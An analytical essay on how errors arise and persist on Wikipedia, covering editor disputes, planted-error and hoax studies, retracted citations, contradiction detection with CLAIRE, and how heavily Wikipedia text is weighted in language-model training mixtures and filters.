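This account comes from one participant, who isn't neutral. The editor says they hate Schmidhuber "with a passion" and plainly doesn't know who made the Transformer edits. They give no reason for the revert and cite no rule to support it. The comment is decent evidence that these disputes happened, but weak evidence about who was behind them or which side followed the policies.

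The editor raises a serious objection to the phrase, though, calling the claim an argument by pun because similar words don't make two ideas the same. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating errors" in 1962, but the editor doesn't think this settles who invented backpropagation either.

### Why the rules handle priority badly

Wikipedia's rules work well for the dates in this dispute, because anyone can check that a paper appeared in 1991 and contains a certain formula. But suppose an editor writes that Schmidhuber published the formula in 1991, that the Transformer uses a similar one, and that Schmidhuber therefore invented the core of the Transformer. That conclusion is original research, and so is the opposite conclusion, that the 1991 paper hardly matters. Ranking contributions is analysis, so the editor needs a reliable source that has already ranked them.

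Such sources exist, but the people who write them often have a stake in who gets credit. Schmidhuber's blog posts fail the same conditions as the overlooked engineer's account of the bridge. His journal articles make much the same argument and aren't self-published, so an editor can cite them. On the other side, Bengio co-wrote a standard textbook, *Deep Learning* (2016), with Ian Goodfellow, its first author. Schmidhuber says he anticipated Goodfellow's best-known invention too.

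Schmidhuber and Hinton could both be right about the facts and still want the article to name different people, because they disagree about what deserves credit. Schmidhuber favors whoever published a method first. After he criticized an award to Hinton, Hinton replied in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, only to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations.

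An editor can follow the neutrality policy by writing "Schmidhuber argues that" and citing him. The editor must then decide how many sentences the claim gets, and whether it belongs in the article on the Transformer or only in the one on Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber believes that most reliable sources cite the famous names because everybody else does. Editors can't tell by counting sources whether he is right, in which case Wikipedia will do the same, or is exaggerating, in which case the policy protects readers from one man's view of history.

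### Do editors reject primary sources?

In the same LessWrong thread, the essayist Gwern blamed the poor quality of Wikipedia's deep learning articles on its sourcing rules. Gwern argued that "deletionists", editors who lean toward removing material, accept only news reports because those are secondary sources. Gwern added that these editors hate research papers, which contain the good information, and that there are few good textbooks to use instead. Another user replied that academic papers are "definitely fair game" and make up most of Wikipedia's citations.

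The written policy mostly supports the reply. An editor may cite a research paper for what a method does, but needs a secondary source for how important it is. A paper's review of earlier work can also count as a secondary source on that work. The experience of the editor who rewrote the machine learning articles is also evidence against Gwern's stronger claim. The old article on generative adversarial networks, a way of training image generators, had barely any equations and read like a paraphrase of ten news reports. The editor replaced most of it with a mathematical treatment and didn't report anyone stopping them.

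Gwern's stronger argument is that an editor who dislikes material can remove it even when the rules allow it, and that deleting is much quicker than writing. Gwern's example is disappearing polymorphs, crystal forms that chemists once made but can't make again. After Gwern publicized a passage about them, an editor cut most of it, and two other editors later wrote a new article solid enough to survive his objections. Gwern guessed that this took them at least a hundred times as much effort as the deletion.

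The thread also shows why editors are wary of confident newcomers. Closed Limelike Curves had started it to urge LessWrong users to fix Wikipedia's articles on decision theory, calling them "a horrific mess". Another user then read some of them and found errors that Closed Limelike Curves had added. One article confused two principles with similar names. The independence axiom says that if you prefer one outcome to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which you can violate while satisfying the independence axiom, says roughly that your choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available.

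The article also got the mathematics of the independence axiom wrong. It said in effect that if Bad is strictly worse than Good, then for any probability p

p·N + (1 − p)·Bad is strictly worse than p·N + (1 − p)·Good

At p = 1, this implies that N is strictly worse than itself. Closed Limelike Curves admitted introducing one substantial error, confusing the two principles, and some minor ones about strict inequalities. The editor knew the subject fairly well and wanted to improve the articles. A strict demand for sources might have caught the errors.

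### The allegation about LessWrong's article

The blogger TracingWoodgrains alleges in *Reliable Sources* (2024) that David Gerard, a volunteer Wikipedia administrator since 2004, spent years slanting Wikipedia's article on LessWrong against the site. Gerard had been a regular on LessWrong until 2014. He was also a prolific editor of RationalWiki, a separate site whose writers mock ideas they consider cranky, including many of LessWrong's.

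Much of the dispute is about neoreaction, a far-right movement opposed to democracy. A TechCrunch article had mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong and similar sites. TracingWoodgrains accepts that this was accurate but objects to how much weight the Wikipedia article gave it. According to the essay, Gerard gave neoreaction its own section and, when he created it, deleted a survey he had added earlier, in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's users identified with the movement. He had also spent six months helping a friend research, edit and publicize a book about neoreaction that discussed LessWrong, and then cited an essay about that book in the Wikipedia article.

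In 2019 an editor called PDVk deleted the section, arguing that its sources had taken their claims from RationalWiki or from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. Gerard asked for proof and sought support on a noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed. When TracingWoodgrains wrote the essay, the article was still largely as Gerard had shaped it, although he could no longer edit it.

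If PDVk was right, this was circular citation, but the evidence is weak. TracingWoodgrains asked a German newspaper that had repeated the connection for its source, but the editors no longer had the notes. The essay's suggestion that the newspaper relied on one of Gerard's articles is a guess.

Gerard declined to comment, telling TracingWoodgrains that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time". Earlier, when other editors accused him of a conflict of interest over an article on Scott Alexander, a popular writer from the LessWrong community, he called the claim bizarre and asked for evidence from his Wikipedia edits. He told LessWrong users that sources cited him because he was an expert on the subject. In a related dispute, he argued that advocates of a fringe movement and people who merely aren't advocates are not equivalent camps.

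TracingWoodgrains admits to being "a close onlooker" with strong opinions. The edits are public and dated, so the account is much stronger on who added and removed what than on why. An editor with no grudge who thought the press had covered LessWrong mainly for its oddities might have made many of the same changes. Even Closed Limelike Curves, who calls Gerard "mean to rationalists", doesn't blame him for the bad articles on decision theory, which he left alone.

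Nearly everything in the disputed section had a citation, so the sourcing rule couldn't settle the dispute. The editors had to judge which true statements deserved space, and a persistent editor who knows the policies well has a big advantage in that kind of argument. Defenders of the sourcing rule hope it keeps editors from winning disputes just because they have the most free time, but it does this much better when the dispute is about a date than when it is about emphasis.

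### How common such cases are

We know about Roth's complaint because he was a famous novelist and The New Yorker printed his letter. Messer-Kruse published his complaint in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He told NPR he wasn't sure that everyone could lobby for changes from outside Wikipedia the way he had.

Successful corrections to Wikipedia don't usually make the news, but two became public because NPR invited listeners to call in. A man from Tulsa had noticed that Wikipedia credited the actor Ty Hardin with the wrong television role. He cited Hardin's own website, and the fix went through within a week. Another caller, a geologist, needed about six attempts over a month to correct an article on rock formations in Montana, even with support from the state geological survey.

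Circular citations and hoaxes have the opposite problem, since people learn only of the ones that fail. The toaster story became a case when somebody exposed it, while an equally good hoax that nobody has exposed still looks like an ordinary article. Input calls it "practically impossible" to know how common circular citations are.

The few famous cases are consistent with a wide range of error rates. English Wikipedia had about 3.8 million articles in early 2012. If one in a thousand contained a false statement that the rules protected, there were 3,800 such articles, while a rate of one in a hundred thousand would mean 38. Either number could produce a few news stories a year, so estimating the actual rate requires a random sample of articles.

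## Planted errors, edit histories and audits: how many errors Wikipedia holds and how long they last

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from famous cases, so they have studied errors more systematically. Some planted false statements in articles and timed their removal. Others traced known errors through articles' edit histories or checked samples of Wikipedia's text for mistakes.

### Planted errors

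In 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, added 13 false statements to Wikipedia articles. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), two of them were that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing. Halavais expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but editors removed all 13 within three hours. The programmer Simon Willison, who linked to Halavais's own account in *31st August 2004*, also reported that editors had spotted every one within hours.

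Halavais posted all 13 errors under one pseudonym, which weakens that result. Editors can list all the changes an account has made, so anyone who became suspicious of one error could check the other twelve. Editors may therefore have discovered only one of the errors independently.

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, tried to avoid this problem. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), he added small, unsourced "fibs" to articles about philosophers in late 2007 and made them as hard to link to one another as he could. He claimed that Kant's poetry was much admired, that Aquinas encouraged the eating of beans, and that Wittgenstein twice paid fines for misusing strychnine on squirrels.

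Magnus's raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, lists 36 fibs in 35 articles. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 and marked three more as needing a citation, which left 18 untouched. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) put the median response time at 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for the less prominent articles.

Editors caught 16 of the 36 fibs (44%) in the first nine hours, but only two of the remaining 20 (10%) in the next 39 hours. Some editors patrol the list of recent changes, but a new edit soon drops off it. After that, a false statement is corrected only if a reader happens to doubt it. An error that survives its first day may therefore last a long time, although a 48-hour study can't measure how long.

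Magnus also didn't fully hide the links between his edits. One editor removed the fibs about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and T. H. Green in a row, and another did the same with those about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas. Anderson reported that editors following one user's changes in this way removed 20–25% of the fibs. A single lie from someone who never edits again is probably less likely to be removed quickly than Magnus's total suggests.

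Luck also mattered. Magnus added the false claim that David Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen until a shoulder injury forced him to stop, and nobody touched it for almost 52 hours. Then an anonymous vandal filled part of the article with sexually explicit nonsense, and the editor who undid the vandalism noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a citation.

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results". In a blog post about the repeat, *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus passed on a remark by the computer scientist Jim Hendler that Wikipedia's community had changed its practices to deal with at least some of the early worries about it. Those changes may have done a lot of good elsewhere, but they don't seem to have made editors much better at catching small, unsourced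 lies.

### Errors in the edit history

Edit histories let researchers study errors they didn't plant, over much longer periods. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave (2004) drew article histories as colored bands, with one color for each editor's text, to see which text lasted. About half of mass deletions, where someone wipes out most of a page, were reversed within three minutes. Wikipedia handles this kind of vandalism best because anyone can spot it without knowing the subject.

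Viégas and colleagues also found that the first text on a page tends to survive longer, and with fewer changes, than text added later. This isn't necessarily bad, because the first editor often writes the basic description of the subject, which later editors have little reason to change. But any mistakes in that first text also tend to last longer.

The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found something similar for political slant. They scored articles on US politics by whether they used phrases that Republicans or Democrats in Congress favored. In 2012 they concluded that Wikipedia's coverage had moved from left to right. The Signpost (2023) attributes this mainly to new articles with a pro-Republican slant. In a later paper, Greenstein and Zhu confirmed that "most articles change only mildly from their initial slant". The average can therefore improve while older articles barely change.

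These results concern slant, which is different from error, and they may not hold for other topics. The Signpost contrasted them with a newer paper in the American Political Science Review, which found that Wikipedia articles had generally shifted against fringe views.

Hoaxes are a cleaner test because nobody defends them as a matter of interpretation. Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec (2016) examined about 20,000 articles that editors had exposed as hoaxes. Editors caught roughly 90% of them within about an hour, but about 1%, or roughly 200 articles, lasted more than a year. These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody had exposed yet.

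An article on a fictional American composer, Jacob Isaacson, stayed on Wikipedia for seventeen years. It described his links to the Fluxus art movement and his "minimalist compositions". The editor who nominated it for deletion searched Google Scholar and the Internet Archive and found nothing. The only trace of Isaacson elsewhere was a 2008 film festival program, which advertised a performance of his final "Colortone Experiment". Kumar and colleagues' count would have missed the hoax if someone had exposed it a year after they finished.

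### Citations to retracted papers

Retracted papers don't have this problem. When a journal retracts a paper for fraud, error or another fault, it announces the retraction, so researchers know which citations need attention whether or not Wikipedia's editors have noticed. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) used these retractions in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* to produce the best available measurement of how long a known fault lasts.

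Researchers found 833 retracted papers that English Wikipedia articles had cited, in 1,181 pairs of paper and article. They searched about 824,000 old versions of those articles to find when each citation appeared and disappeared. In 608 pairs, an editor had cited the paper before it was retracted. In another 237, an editor cited it after the retraction without mentioning the retraction in the text. These 845 problem citations made up 71.6% of the total. In the other 336, the editor mentioned the retraction when adding the citation.

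Shi and colleagues measured how long each problem citation lasted, from when the paper was both retracted and cited in the article until an editor removed the citation or added a warning to the article's text. They excluded 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. Of the remaining 762, 278 were still uncorrected when they collected their data in October 2024.

Those 278 are awkward to average, because nobody knows when they will end. Leaving them out would make Wikipedia's editors look faster than they are. Shi and colleagues used a standard method from medical research, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of citations still uncorrected after t days as

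S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of citations that editors corrected on day i, nᵢ is the number still uncorrected and under observation just before, and the product runs over all days up to t. An uncorrected citation counts in nᵢ until the researchers could no longer observe it.

S(t) falls to one half at 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. The differences between fields are large:

| Field of the retracted paper | Citations | Median time to correction |
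|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

At least one citation had gone uncorrected for 6,107 days, which is almost 17 years.

The 3.7-year figure may overstate the harm. A program called RetractionBot had at some point flagged 59% of the citations with warnings in the reference list, but Shi and colleagues don't count these as corrections because most readers never look there. Only about half of the citations were to papers that journals had retracted for misconduct, error or unreliable results. A paper retracted over an authorship dispute may still be accurate, and a sentence can be true even if it cites a bad paper.

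Retracted papers are also a small share of the roughly 1.6 million scientific papers Wikipedia cites, at 0.034%, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Laura Kurek, a researcher who wasn't involved in the study, considered this worth noting and said that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right". Haohan Shi, the lead author, replied that the percentage is low only because retractions are rare everywhere. Shi's argument is stronger, because in the health sciences, Wikipedia articles cite 2.2% of all retracted papers but only 0.64% of the others. This is probably because striking results attract both attention and scrutiny, rather than because editors seek out bad papers.

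Shi and colleagues then looked at which citations editors corrected sooner. At any given time, the correction rate was 68% higher for papers that anyone can read for free than for those behind a paywall. It was also higher after a RetractionBot warning and for papers that had attracted more attention on Twitter, although the Twitter effect faded with time. The rate was 15% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in a paper's academic citations (on a logarithmic scale). Most of these results fit the explanation that editors fix the problems they notice, but the study wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't prove that a bot warning causes a correction.

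### Audits and CLAIRE

An audit samples text and looks for mistakes directly. In the most famous one, in 2005, the journal *Nature* had experts review 42 science articles from Wikipedia and their counterparts in Encyclopædia Britannica. They counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article, respectively. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica disputed the method and many of the verdicts, and *Nature* stood by the results. The articles have changed a great deal since then, so the audit is now mostly of historical interest.

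Experts are expensive, and 42 articles is a tiny sample. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, made the job easier by looking only for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. In those places, at least one statement must be wrong, and no outside source is needed to see it. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article on Costa gives his birth date as February 27, 1902, which would make him 34.

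Such pairs are hard to find because the second statement could be anywhere among millions of articles. Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to search for them. It starts from an atomic fact, a short statement that a person could check on its own. In the main experiments, a language model (GPT-4o) writes a search query, and the search software returns 15 passages, tables or fact boxes from a November 1, 2024 copy of Wikipedia. The model uses them to identify what is missing and searches again, for up to ten steps. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or get an explanation of a technical term such as a tie-break in tennis. Finally, it scores the fact from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a contradiction is more likely.

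To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people who checked the evidence confirmed 23, so nearly half of the flags were false alarms. The estimate and its 99% margin of error are

23/700 = 3.3%

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) = 1.7%

Between 1.6% and 5.0% of facts would then contradict something else in Wikipedia, which comes to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia.

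Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions, and nobody searched by hand for contradictions to the 656 facts it didn't flag. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't account for sampling error. The true rate could be below 3.3% if the 700 facts happened to include unusually many contradicted ones, so "at least 1.6%" is the safer claim.

The people checking the evidence also had to make judgment calls. If one article gives a city 4.8 million people and another gives 5 million, the difference could be a contradiction or just rounding. The researchers wrote guidelines for such cases when they built WikiCollide, a separate collection of 955 labeled facts. They did part of the labeling themselves and hired 17 people with graduate degrees who had passed a test. Each annotator saw the passages that CLAIRE had found, along with an argument for each side, and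 spent an average of 6.5 minutes per fact.

The researchers labeled 331 of the 955 facts (34.7%) as inconsistent, but they had deliberately picked facts that were likely to conflict, so this figure isn't an error rate. Over half of the contradictions were numerical, and 23% of all contradictions involved numbers, often years, that differed by exactly one. Another 10.6% arose because articles defined the same term differently, so both could be right by their own definitions.

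The overall 3.3% isn't Wikipedia's error rate either. The true rate could be lower, because when two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be correct. If every contradiction consisted of one true and one false statement, only half of the contradicted facts would be false. The true rate could also be higher, because CLAIRE can't find an error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. If only one article mentions the bridge, 1931 passes. An internal search is worst at finding the errors that have spread most widely. If five articles mention the bridge and all give 1931, as you would expect when editors have copied the date from the same newspaper, the date still passes.

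Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, from 17.7% in history to 5.6% in mathematics. Every rate they mention is above the overall 3.3%, so the subject rates can't be shares of confirmed contradictions in the same random sample. History articles plausibly contradict each other more often than mathematics articles do, but the percentages aren't usable.

In a small study, CLAIRE helped editors find contradictions faster. Eight experienced editors, with a median of 2,124 edits, spent 30 minutes searching one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes searching another with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident. The researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so editors would spend more of their time on false alarms in an ordinary article.

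CLAIRE isn't reliable enough to work without people. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact from WikiCollide's test set, it gives the contradictory one the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It often confuses people who share a name. It was tested with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

Editors had labeled very few of these contradictions. Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* mentions another project that collected about 1,200 articles carrying the tags editors use to warn of inconsistent content. Bayer also checked the main example in Semnani and colleagues' paper, which comes from a test set built from Wikipedia. François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but the fact box in the article on the title still dated its creation to 1492, the year he was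 born, even though the researchers had already reported the error.

### Other languages

Editors write each language edition separately, so the editions can also contradict one another. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, compared tables from nine geography articles in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. For the mountain K2, the Chinese table gave a death rate of 29.5% and the Italian one 26.5%. The German table listed 80 deaths in 302 ascents, which rounds to 26.5%, the same as the Italian figure, though Cappa and colleagues give it as 26.4% and count it as a third answer.

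They also found that the English edition lists Mount Everest at 8,849 meters and another edition lists it at 8,848. They link the difference to the mountain's growth of about two millimeters a year, but at that rate it would take 500 years to add a meter. The more likely reason is that one edition hadn't been updated since China and Nepal announced a new measurement of 8,848.86 meters in 2020. This is a pilot study with hand-picked articles, so it shows what kinds of conflict occur but not how often. Some of the inconsistencies they count, such as a column that only one edition includes, aren't errors.

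The English articles in the sample had an average of 94.6 references and the Dutch ones 4.9. If the number of references is a rough guide to how much work editors have put in, we can infer little about the smaller editions from an error rate for English Wikipedia.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of Wikipedia's non-English editions, ran all of them through the kind of filter that developers normally use to clean up text from the open web. The filter removed a large share of the text. Much of what it removed was text in the wrong language or script, near-identical placeholder articles, and bot-generated pages. Language models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the unfiltered text, and the gains were largest for the weakest editions.

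This filter measures whether text looks like good writing in the right language, so it could reject a repetitive but correct bot-made page about a village and pass a well-written hoax. Still, an edition with thousands of bot-made pages probably has thousands that no one has checked.

### Rules or lack of attention?

Together, these studies show fairly clearly that editors remove most obvious vandalism within minutes or hours, while plausible mistakes on pages that few people read can last for years. They offer much less evidence about whether Wikipedia's sourcing rules are to blame.

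In most of these cases, Wikipedia's sourcing rules justified removing the error. Magnus's fibs had no sources, so any editor could have deleted them immediately. The editor who removed the fib about Michel Foucault after three minutes sent a warning against "adding content without citing a reliable source". A lack of reliable sources was also the stated reason for deleting the article on Jacob Isaacson, which had lasted seventeen years because nobody who looked at it had doubted it.

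The retraction study is the strongest evidence that errors can persist through lack of attention alone. Anyone who wanted to correct one of those 762 citations could cite a retraction notice from a reputable journal, whereas the granddaughter with the letters had no published source. Corrections still typically took years. The one hint of entrenchment is that they took longer for heavily cited papers, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source with such a good reputation.

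Editors also don't focus their attention where it is most useful. Medelyan, Milne and colleagues (2008), in *Mining meaning from Wikipedia*, noted that some of the most vicious early edit wars were over the singer Freddie Mercury's ancestry and the spelling of "yoghurt". Even careful review misses a lot of errors. Bayer's *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025) reports that ChatGPT found valid errors in 28 of 31 featured articles, Wikipedia's best.

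These studies don't show that the sourcing rules hardly matter, because none of them looked at the errors those rules protect. Nobody planted a false statement supported by a respectable but mistaken newspaper story and timed its removal. Contradictions within Wikipedia are a different case, because editors usually have a published source for each side.

The two causes also multiply each other, so dividing the blame between them may not make sense. Suppose someone who knows the right answer tries to fix an error once every n years on average, and other editors revert a share r of these attempts. If the attempts are independent, the error lasts on average

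n / (1 − r) years

Suppose somebody tries to correct an error on a busy page every week. Even if the rules block 90% of those attempts, the error lasts only about ten weeks on average. If somebody tries only once every four years, as might happen on a quiet page, blocking half the attempts raises the error's average life from four years to eight. When the only evidence for a correction is private, the rules block nearly every attempt and the error could last indefinitely.

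Real attempts to correct an error aren't independent, because people who get reverted tend to give up, and the next person may find that editors on the talk page already consider the matter settled. The rules would then keep errors in place longer than the formula implies. Earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues found that a few users can also end up controlling what stays in small language editions, which would raise r for reasons that have little to do with sourcing.

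The retraction study gives a rough estimate of n for one kind of error. To estimate r, researchers would need a random sample of reverted attempts to change sourced statements, and experts to judge which attempts were right. Collecting the sample would be easier than judging it, because the edit histories are public.

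## Training data records: how heavily Wikipedia counts

An error that stays in a Wikipedia article for years gets into successive dumps and the models that developers train on them. How often the error comes up in training depends on the data mixture, which is how much text the developer draws from each source. Some developers publish their mixtures in enough detail to work this out.

Suppose Wikipedia contains W tokens and makes up a share s of a training run of T tokens. The average Wikipedia article then appears in training

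e = s × T / W

times. One full pass over a text is called an epoch, so e is the number of epochs. Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share than its size implies, so the model makes more passes over it than over other text.

### GPT-3, The Pile and LLaMA

Wikipedia used to make up a large share of language models' training data. Johnson and Lescak note that it supplied more than half of the data for BERT, which Google released in 2018.

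In 2020, OpenAI published the training mixture for GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists about 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, which were used 3.4 times in a training run of 300 billion tokens. The largest source was 410 billion tokens of filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but training used less than half of that text (0.44 epochs).

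3.4 / 0.44 ≈ 7.7

Each Wikipedia token therefore counted nearly eight times as much as a token of filtered web text. This ratio is approximate because the published numbers are rounded. The listed 3% share gives 0.03 × 300 / 3 = 3.0 epochs rather than 3.4, which lowers the ratio to about seven.

Brown and colleagues deliberately drew more often on the datasets they considered better. In return, they accepted "a small amount of overfitting", meaning the model might learn those texts too closely.

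Wikipedia was still a small part of GPT-3's training, at about 10 billion tokens compared with 180 billion from Common Crawl. Its training data mix also favored WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 2.9 passes over it.

The research group EleutherAI followed GPT-3's example in The Pile, a public training corpus built from 22 datasets. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues list 6.38 GiB of English Wikipedia, 0.8% of the raw text. They included it three times, which raised its share to 1.5%, and included their Common Crawl text once. Medical papers from the PubMed Central archive made up 14.4%, more than nine times Wikipedia's share.

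Wikipedia made up a larger share of LLaMA's training data than of GPT-3's, but Meta gave it less extra weight relative to web text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that Wikipedia supplied 4.5% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens. The model trained on Wikipedia for 2.45 epochs and on Common Crawl for 1.10, so each Wikipedia token counted 2.2 times as much as a Common Crawl token. Wikipedia's share was larger than in GPT-3 because Meta used 20 language editions, which come to roughly 26 billion tokens by the formula above. Each English article appeared fewer times than it had in GPT-3's training.

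### Open corpora of 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute collected 9.31 trillion tokens, including 3.69 billion from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The mix used for the main stage of training had 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 2.51 billion, or 0.04%, came from those two sites. That is 0.68 times the number collected from them, so the average article appeared less than once. The same ratio for web pages is 0.55, so Wikipedia text was weighted only about 1.2 times as heavily as web text.

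The researchers repeated other sources much more than Wikipedia. Mathematical web pages appeared about 4.5 times on average, and code three times. They also ranked the ordinary web pages on each topic by quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. A top-rated web page could therefore appear about ten times as often as the average Wikipedia article, whereas GPT-3's training data favored Wikipedia.

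They based this choice on predicted test scores, not on a belief that Wikipedia was bad. They trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of tests. They also argue that a valuable but small source may have little effect in a run of trillions of tokens, and is better saved for midtraining, a later stage on about 100 billion selected tokens.

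Midtraining for *Olmo 3* included 3 billion tokens of a synthetic question-and-answer dataset called "Wiki To RCQA", whose name suggests it was made from Wikipedia. If so, Olmo 3 was trained on more Wikipedia-derived text in midtraining than in the main stage, though the main stage was about sixty times as long. The Wikipedia-derived text in the two stages totals 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.09% of their combined training data.

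Apertus, a Swiss model trained on more than 1,800 languages, also used Wikipedia late in training. *Apertus* (2025) lists a multilingual Wikipedia dataset of 33 billion tokens only in the last of five stages, which covered the final 1.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The datasets for that stage total about 2.98 trillion tokens, so training used only about half of that data. If the training program drew on each dataset in proportion to its size, Apertus trained on about 17 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which is 1.1% of the last stage and 0.1% of the whole run.

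Some recent training runs include even less Wikipedia text. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on a set of experimental language models, recounted the Olmo 3 mix with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and found 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, still 0.04% of the mix. A run of 2 trillion tokens on this mix covers only 30% of the Wikipedia text, so the model is never trained on most of the Wikipedia articles in the mix.

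*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on four public collections of web pages, code and mathematics, each for 0.89 epochs. Its developers didn't add Wikipedia as a separate source, so any Wikipedia text must have come in with the web pages.

| Training mix | Separate Wikipedia data | Share of training | Epochs of Wikipedia | Epochs of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 | 0.44 |
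| The Pile (2020) | 6.38 GiB | 1.5% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 83 GB | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Apertus (2025) | 33 billion tokens | about 0.1% | about 0.5 | varied by stage |
| Olmo 3 (2025), main stage | 3.69 billion tokens | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | none | none | none | 0.89 |

The Apertus row relies on the assumption about proportional sampling, and the epochs for Olmo 3 come from dividing its published token counts.

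### What happens as the corpus grows

Wikipedia's share fell mainly because developers added so much other text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models whose training mix included 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia, almost exactly as much as the Olmo 3 researchers collected. But the whole mix had only 60 billion tokens, so Wikipedia made up 6% of it.

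Developers could maintain Wikipedia's share of training data by repeating it. To make up 3% of a 15-trillion-token run, the same share it had in GPT-3's training, Wikipedia would have to supply 450 billion tokens. That would take about 122 epochs of the 3.69 billion Wikipedia tokens collected for Olmo 3.

This would probably waste computing power. Pyysalo, Wolf, Raffel and their co-authors trained models with up to 9 billion weights on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied how often the text repeated. Up to four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as new text, but further repetition helped less. Four epochs of English Wikipedia come to about 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token run. Four epochs of the multilingual dataset used for Apertus would come to 0.9%. These experiments repeated the whole training set rather than one small part of it, so four is only a rough guide.

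Wikipedia's share of the training data is a misleading number for someone tracing an error. Between GPT-3 and Olmo 3, that share fell by a factor of about 70, but the number of times an average article appeared fell only by a factor of five, from 3.4 to 0.68. The rest of the drop came from adding other text, most of which is unrelated to the article.

Suppose Wikipedia says a bridge opened in 1931 and a local history website says 1913. Under GPT-3's mixture, 1931 would appear nearly eight times for every appearance of 1913, assuming the website got through the filter. Under Olmo 3's mixture, the ratio depends on the website's quality score, because the researchers might have repeated the site seven times or dropped it. If Wikipedia is the only source that mentions the bridge, 1931 is the only opening date in the training data, however many trillions of tokens the developers add about other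 subjects. It would take training experiments to show whether one or three appearances are enough to change a model's answer.

### Filters that learned from Wikipedia

Wikipedia has also influenced which other web pages get into a corpus. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random web pages, then discarded every Common Crawl page that it didn't classify as a reference. The remaining pages made up 67% of LLaMA's training mix, about fifteen times the share of Wikipedia's own text.

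They gave few details, but *RedPajama* (2024), which describes an attempt to rebuild LLaMA's training data, explains how to make such a filter. Its developers extracted 38 million web addresses from a copy of English Wikipedia and downloaded 300,000 of the pages. After some cleaning, they trained a classifier on the individual words in those pages.

A classifier like this favors pages whose vocabulary resembles that of the news reports, journal articles and other pages that Wikipedia's editors cite. It doesn't check whether a page is accurate, or even whether Wikipedia cites it. The newspaper story that misprinted 1931 would probably pass, while a chatty forum post from the granddaughter giving the right date might not. Wikipedia's sourcing choices therefore shaped the rest of the corpus only through the kind of language that reliable sources tend to use.

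For GPT-3's filter, Brown and colleagues used Wikipedia's own articles as examples of good text, along with WebText and books. The examples of bad text came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Their classifier gave each web page a score, and a program kept the page if a random number was greater than 1 minus the score. They drew the number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page works out to

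P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stays. The probability of staying is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and about 0.2% at 0. The randomness let in a few pages that didn't look like any of the good examples.

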